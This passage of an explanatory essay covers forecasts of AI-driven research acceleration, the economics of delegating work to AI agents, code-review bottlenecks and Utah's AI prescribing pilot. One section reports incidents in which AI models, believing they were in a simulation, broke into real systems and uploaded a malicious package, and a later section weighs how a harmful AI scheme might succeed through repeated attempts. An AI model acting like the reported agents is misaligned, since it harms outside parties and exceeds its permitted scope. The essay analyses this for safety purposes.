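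The shape of the curve is also uncertain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the scores and found that they also fit well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. A forecaster shouldn't extend a one-off jump into the future, so on this reading the continuing acceleration is smaller.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but its reasons for crediting AI aren't public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence,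 even with access to it.

Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the question that matters most for the forecast. METR is easier to trust because it openly criticised the redactions and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers saw "signs of life". So progress doubled while AI still lacked at least one ability required for full automation.

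### The November forecast

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale, the result is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

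All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028, which is a much higher standard than matching ordinary people. Their methods gave these dates for the superhuman researcher:

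| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's own estimates of AI's uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the older model that match a speedup of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |

The methods rely on overlapping evidence, much of it from a single company over about a year, so their rough agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The February date also shifted to a later one when the team added the condition that AI's speedup had been only 1.2 in May.

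Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why a doubling is a bigger change than it sounds. In her simple model, better algorithms need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments, in equal measure:

pace of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

Algorithms are only one source of better models, so she estimates that algorithms had to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If computing power for experiments grew no faster than before, labour had to become four to nine times as effective. She raises this to about ten because each new idea takes more work to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

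If the scarcer input set the limit, as in the weakest-ability model, extra labour would have achieved almost nothing without extra computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's result rules out so strict a limit. He now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he did before, but he is unsure whether progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power might still slow it later. He is less confident of an explosion in AI capabilities than Lifland and colleagues are. Among other reactions, *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that many people remain sceptical.

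The old argument about missing abilities is now largely about research taste. In a typical run of the filtered model, AI already had the taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, but this estimate was inferred from the speed of progress rather than measured directly. In direct tests, AI models showed little taste when designing tests for METR or ranking their own experiments for Kanke. If AI's taste is worse than the estimate, people may have been choosing the research directions while AI did the rest faster. Progress could then stay fast for some time without AI being ready to replace those people.

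## What the gaps mean for autonomy and delegation

An employer can hand work to AI that falls short of AGI, but needs to know which weaknesses will cause trouble when nobody is checking the work and how much checking would cost.

Delegation means handing over a task together with the decisions it involves. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes this from splitting a job into pieces, because whoever delegates also passes on authority and has to settle who is responsible for the result. Autonomy means acting without approval of each step. The traveller can delegate the whole repair of her trip but give the agent little autonomy, by requiring her consent before every purchase. She can also give it complete autonomy over a small task, such as sorting her holiday photos.

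Capability is also distinct from autonomy, though writers on autonomy don't always separate the two. The OECD definition in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) treats autonomy as the ability to operate without human intervention. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats it as something the developer decides. In its running example, the agent's model, tools and request stay the same, and only the user's role changes, from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. The second usage is better for deciding what to delegate, because a company can easily grant full autonomy to an agent that does the job badly.

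Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", sort ways of working with AI into six levels of autonomy. The last column applies them to the cancelled flight:

| Level | Who does what | The traveller's trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The person does everything | She rings the airline |
| 1. Tool | The person is in control and automates small sub-tasks | An app translates the ferry timetable |
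| 2. Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when asked | It compares three replacement flights for her |
| 3. Collaborator | Person and AI agree on goals and share the work | They redraw the route together |
| 4. Expert | AI leads, and the person gives guidance or does sub-tasks | It plans the repair and she approves the purchases |
| 5. Agent | AI is fully autonomous | It repairs the trip and tells her afterwards |

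In their account, greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels of autonomy, but people don't have to use them. For example, a learner driver needs a car with the automation off, even if the car could drive itself.

Morris and colleagues gave an autonomous personal assistant as their example of level 5, which they marked as not yet unlocked. Agents can now finish software jobs that take a skilled person a day or more, but this alone doesn't put them at level 5, because Morris and colleagues also assume that a fully autonomous system acts as people would want without constant oversight and knows when to consult them. They suspect that even level 3 works well only if the system is good at judging when to ask for help.

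### What goes wrong when nobody is watching

Most of the harm from weak planning comes from taking actions in the wrong order. Suppose the agent cancels the traveller's old hotel before booking a room in the next city, where every hotel turns out to be full. She could have fixed the written plan by swapping two lines, but once the agent has acted, she has nowhere to sleep. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want much stricter controls on steps that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database or sending an email to an outsider, than on drafting the same email. The best models now plan well when they know the rules, so the most likely cause of such a mistake is that the agent never looked up a rule, such as the hotel's cancellation policy.

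Inconsistency undermines the usual way of building trust, which is to check a few cases and then stop supervising. An agent that fails one case in 20 at random has about a 60% chance of getting through ten trial cases without a mistake. An agent can also contradict itself between conversations. Drawing on older studies, Akinrele and colleagues describe models that fail to keep unstated commitments across related interactions. Such an agent might decide on Monday to leave Thursday free for the ferry, then schedule something else for Thursday in a conversation on Tuesday.

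An error that an agent doesn't notice carries into every later step that depends on it. If an agent booking a trip has the wrong arrival date, the hotel, museum ticket and airport transfer may be consistent with one another but all wrong. A supervisor who only checks for contradictions would approve the whole itinerary.

Errors spread more when agents delegate to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues use a term from management theory, the "zone of indifference", for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. A current model will usually do whatever its safety training doesn't forbid, so in a chain of three agents, a small misunderstanding in the first instruction can reach the third agent without being questioned. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and ask about a request that is permitted but ambiguous.

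An agent must judge how often to raise questions. If it asks the traveller about every museum ticket, she gains little by delegating the booking and will soon approve requests without reading them. If it never asks, it will eventually buy the wrong non-refundable fare. Tomašev and colleagues suspect that models tend to ask too little, because training them to follow instructions and please users makes them less likely to challenge a request.

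### When delegation pays

Whether these failures rule out delegation depends on how common they are, what they cost and how many of them a check would catch. Take a job in which a right result is worth 100. Doing it oneself costs 40 in time, and for now assume that the person never gets it wrong. An agent does the job for next to nothing and is right 95% of the time, but an error that nobody detects costs 1,000. A check costs 5 and catches 90% of errors. A caught error is simply lost work, worth nothing. On average:

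| | Value of right results | Cost of undetected errors | Time or checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do it oneself | 100 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Delegate without a check | 95 | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Delegate with a check | 95 | 5 | 5 | 85 |

In general, delegating is better than doing the job oneself when

p × V − (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L − c > V − s

where p is the agent's accuracy, V the value of a right result, d the share of errors that the check catches, L the cost of an undetected error, c the cost of the check and s the cost of doing the job oneself. With these numbers, an unchecked agent has to be right at least 96.4% of the time. With the check, 82.5% is enough. A cheap and fairly good check can thus do more for delegation than a big improvement in the agent.

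The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If an error is easy to reverse and costs 50 instead of 1,000, unchecked delegation is worth 92.5 and the check costs more than it saves. If the checker is a similar model that makes many of the same mistakes and so catches only half of the agent's errors, the value of checked delegation falls from 85 to 65. A person who makes an undetected error in 2% of jobs gets only 38 from doing the work personally, less than the 45 from an unchecked agent.

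An agent that knows when to ask can replace the check entirely. Of 100 jobs, the agent would get five wrong. Suppose it hands back the ten it is least sure of, four of the five errors are among them, and the owner does those ten herself at a value of 60 each. Of the remaining 90, the agent gets 89 right and one wrong, so the average is

(89 × 100 − 1 × 1,000 + 10 × 60) / 100 = 85

If it picked the ten at random, the average would be 46.5, hardly better than not asking at all.

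Some jobs are hard to check. Tomašev and colleagues propose splitting such a job into smaller parts until someone can verify each one, for example with automated tests or a formal proof, and delegating only then. This is sensible for software but works less well for the airline's Reykjavik route, where the main decision stays as hard to verify as before. They also note that delegation has a fixed overhead, since someone has to explain the job, agree on terms and verify the result. For a short, routine task, that can take more effort than the work is worth.

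### Review becomes the bottleneck

The check in the example costs 5. If it cost 30, delegating the job would be worth exactly as much as doing it oneself, and careful human review of a long piece of work can easily cost that much. The best evidence on what happens then comes from programming, because companies adopted agents there early and their tools record every step.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes, task lists and calendar entries. Because the firms adopted AI tools at different times, the study could compare how work changed at firms that had just adopted a tool and at firms that hadn't, over the same period. This method removes trends common to all firms, but not the effects of any other changes a firm made at the same time, such as reorganising its teams in the month it brought in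 agents.

Programmers became more productive, but the firms' output of software rose by less. With agents, the obstacle was code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes was sent back for revision. The longer reviews may only reflect bigger changes, but the extra revisions suggest that reviewers also found more to fix. Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November, with data on 720,542 engineers up to August 2026. He says the paper supports his view that teams now produce code faster than they can read it.

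A second study found the same narrowing further down the line. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers. AI tools raised the number of commits, which are saved changes to the code, by 180%, but the number of releases by only 30%. The team estimated how well AI effort can stand in for human effort and got an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which is low. If code and human review matter equally, that elasticity gives

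output = ((code⁻³ + review⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

With 2.8 times as much code and the same amount of review, output rises by 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, so only more review could increase output much further. The equal weights are an illustrative assumption, and the elasticity comes from the same data as the 30% figure, so the similarity between that figure and these results doesn't confirm either.

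Review can't be the whole explanation, though. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps across four large app marketplaces but no increase in total use, and faster review wouldn't increase demand. Choosing what to build requires the kind of judgement that AI is least able to provide.

O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* quotes a June 2026 talk by Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. She said that writing code and tests rarely slows her team down any more, but verification, review and security do.

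A manager's "span of control" is the number of workers that one person can supervise properly, and Tomašev and colleagues think companies urgently need to know the equivalent for agents. Suppose a check takes six minutes, so one reviewer can do 80 in an eight-hour day, while ten agents finish 200 jobs. If the other 120 go out unchecked, the average value in the earlier example is

0.4 × 85 + 0.6 × 45 = 61

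which is barely above the 60 from doing the work by hand. The reviewer could instead spend less than two and a half minutes on each job and miss more errors. Of course, she couldn't have done 200 jobs herself. If the alternative is that nobody does them, even an unchecked job is worth 45, and this may be why companies accept so much unreviewed work. The figure would turn negative if accuracy fell below about 91%.

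### Loosening the checks in Utah

A company can also check everything at first and then check less as the agent's record grows. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

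If errors are independent, the formula applied earlier to METR's test designs, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), also gives the highest error rate consistent with n error-free cases in a row at 95% confidence. This limit is roughly 3/n, which gives 3.0% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. A single error among the first 100 would raise the limit to about 4.7%.

Whether such a record is good enough depends on what an error costs. In the delegation example, delegating without checking beats doing the work oneself once the error rate is below 3.6%, so 100 clean cases would justify dropping the check if the person's own work were flawless and the check cost more than it saved. If an undetected error cost 10,000 instead of 1,000, the error rate would have to be below 0.4%. Establishing that would take about 755 clean cases, so even 500 would be too few. Utah chose a low-risk starting point. A patient can usually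 stop using a cream that irritates the skin, so a doctor who reviews the decision a few days later can still correct most mistakes. The same schedule would be reckless for a drug that can do permanent harm with one dose.

The calculation also assumes that the physician recognises every error, but a physician who has approved 90 sensible prescriptions in a row may not read the next ten closely. If physicians caught only half of the errors, 500 apparently clean cases would be compatible with an error rate of 1.2%.

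Rare cases are a bigger problem. If one patient in 1,000 has a condition that makes a certain treatment unsafe, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients has it. The clean record would then contain no evidence about how the AI handles that condition. The weekly samples mainly help detect problems that appear later, for instance after a change to the model. If the error rate rose to 5%, a weekly sample of 20 would have a 64% chance of including at least one error.

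### Models that mistook the real world for a test

An agent's good record is evidence of its reliability only in conditions like those in which it earned that record. The agent therefore has to notice when conditions change. In 2026, some of the strongest models failed to act on signs of such a change. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described their surroundings as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concludes that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

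The first half of that conclusion describes a failure to revise a belief. Suppose a model is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and then gets a clue that is 20 times as likely in the real world as in a simulation. The odds in favour of a simulation fall from 99 to 1 to about 5 to 1, which leaves a 17% chance that the model is in the real world. A second, independent clue of the same strength raises that to 80%. A model that compares each clue separately with its original 99% will dismiss both and never revise its belief.

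The models' mistake was partly understandable. A good simulation looks real, so realistic details are limited evidence that a setting is real. The models had also been told explicitly where they were, and the reluctance to challenge instructions that Tomašev and colleagues describe would make a model slow to doubt it. But an employee told to practise deleting records from a copy of the customer database should stop and check with someone if they notice new orders arriving, and a model should do the same.

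"Recklessly" points to motivation instead. Even a badly mistaken belief might not have excused carrying on. Suppose finishing the exercise brings 100 units of benefit in a simulation and a break-in does 1,000 units of harm in reality. The model should then stop as soon as it thinks there is more than a 9% chance that its surroundings are real. A model that put the chance at 17% and continued would have reasoned correctly about the evidence but given too little weight to the people it might harm. Burnell and colleagues would class willingness to take risks as a propensity, not a capability, and a test of belief revision wouldn't measure it. Anthropic itself judged the behaviour misaligned, which is a judgment about the models' dispositions.

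Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. This makes deliberate wrongdoing less likely, because a model that knew it was attacking a real company and expected to get into trouble would have had a reason to hide the attack. It doesn't help distinguish a sincere mistake from carelessness, since the model wouldn't have much to hide in either case.

Testers could tell the two faults apart by placing a model in a sealed environment with clues of varying strength, asking it to estimate the probability that the environment is real, and watching what it does next. If it answers 1% despite strong clues, it is weighing the evidence badly. If it answers 30% and goes ahead anyway, the fault is in its motivation, provided that the stated number reflects what it actually expects. Practice at weighing evidence might fix the first fault, but it would leave the second untouched or even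 produce a model that takes bigger risks with better information. Most likely both faults contributed to the break-ins, though a properly isolated network would have prevented them in either case.

### Do the gaps also limit the harm?

Weaknesses that make an AI less useful may also make it less dangerous. A system with a harmful goal of its own would have to plan over a long period, give consistent accounts of what it was doing, and catch its own mistakes before anyone else did. If it had a 90% chance of getting each of 20 necessary steps right and couldn't repair mistakes, it would succeed about 12% of the time. Morris and colleagues likewise expect extreme risks mostly from systems that outperform at least 99% of skilled adults across most cognitive tasks, while the risk of a task going wrong should shrink as systems improve.

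This argument is reasonable for long schemes, but it doesn't apply to accidents, because a single wrong step can cause one. An agent can delete the wrong database without any plan, and poor self-checking makes such accidents more likely.

Unreliability also offers little protection when a system can try again. A system with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts. Protection then depends on someone monitoring the system, noticing the failures and stopping further attempts.

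Abilities also do not arrive in a safe order. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that a system might acquire strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. The cybersecurity incidents fit that pattern in a different field, because the models were skilled enough to break into real systems but not careful enough to stop when the evidence suggested that the systems were real. How much a gap limits harm depends on which ability is missing, and a system that lacks research taste or long-term memory can still be very good at breaking into networks.

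Developers are also working to close all these gaps, since they lose customers over each one. Some gaps close without a new model, as when a different harness let GPT-6 Astra keep its reasoning between moves. Anyone who relies on an AI's poor memory to keep it harmless could lose that protection with a software update. A $500 spending limit on the traveller's card is more dependable, because it holds however well the agent learns to plan.
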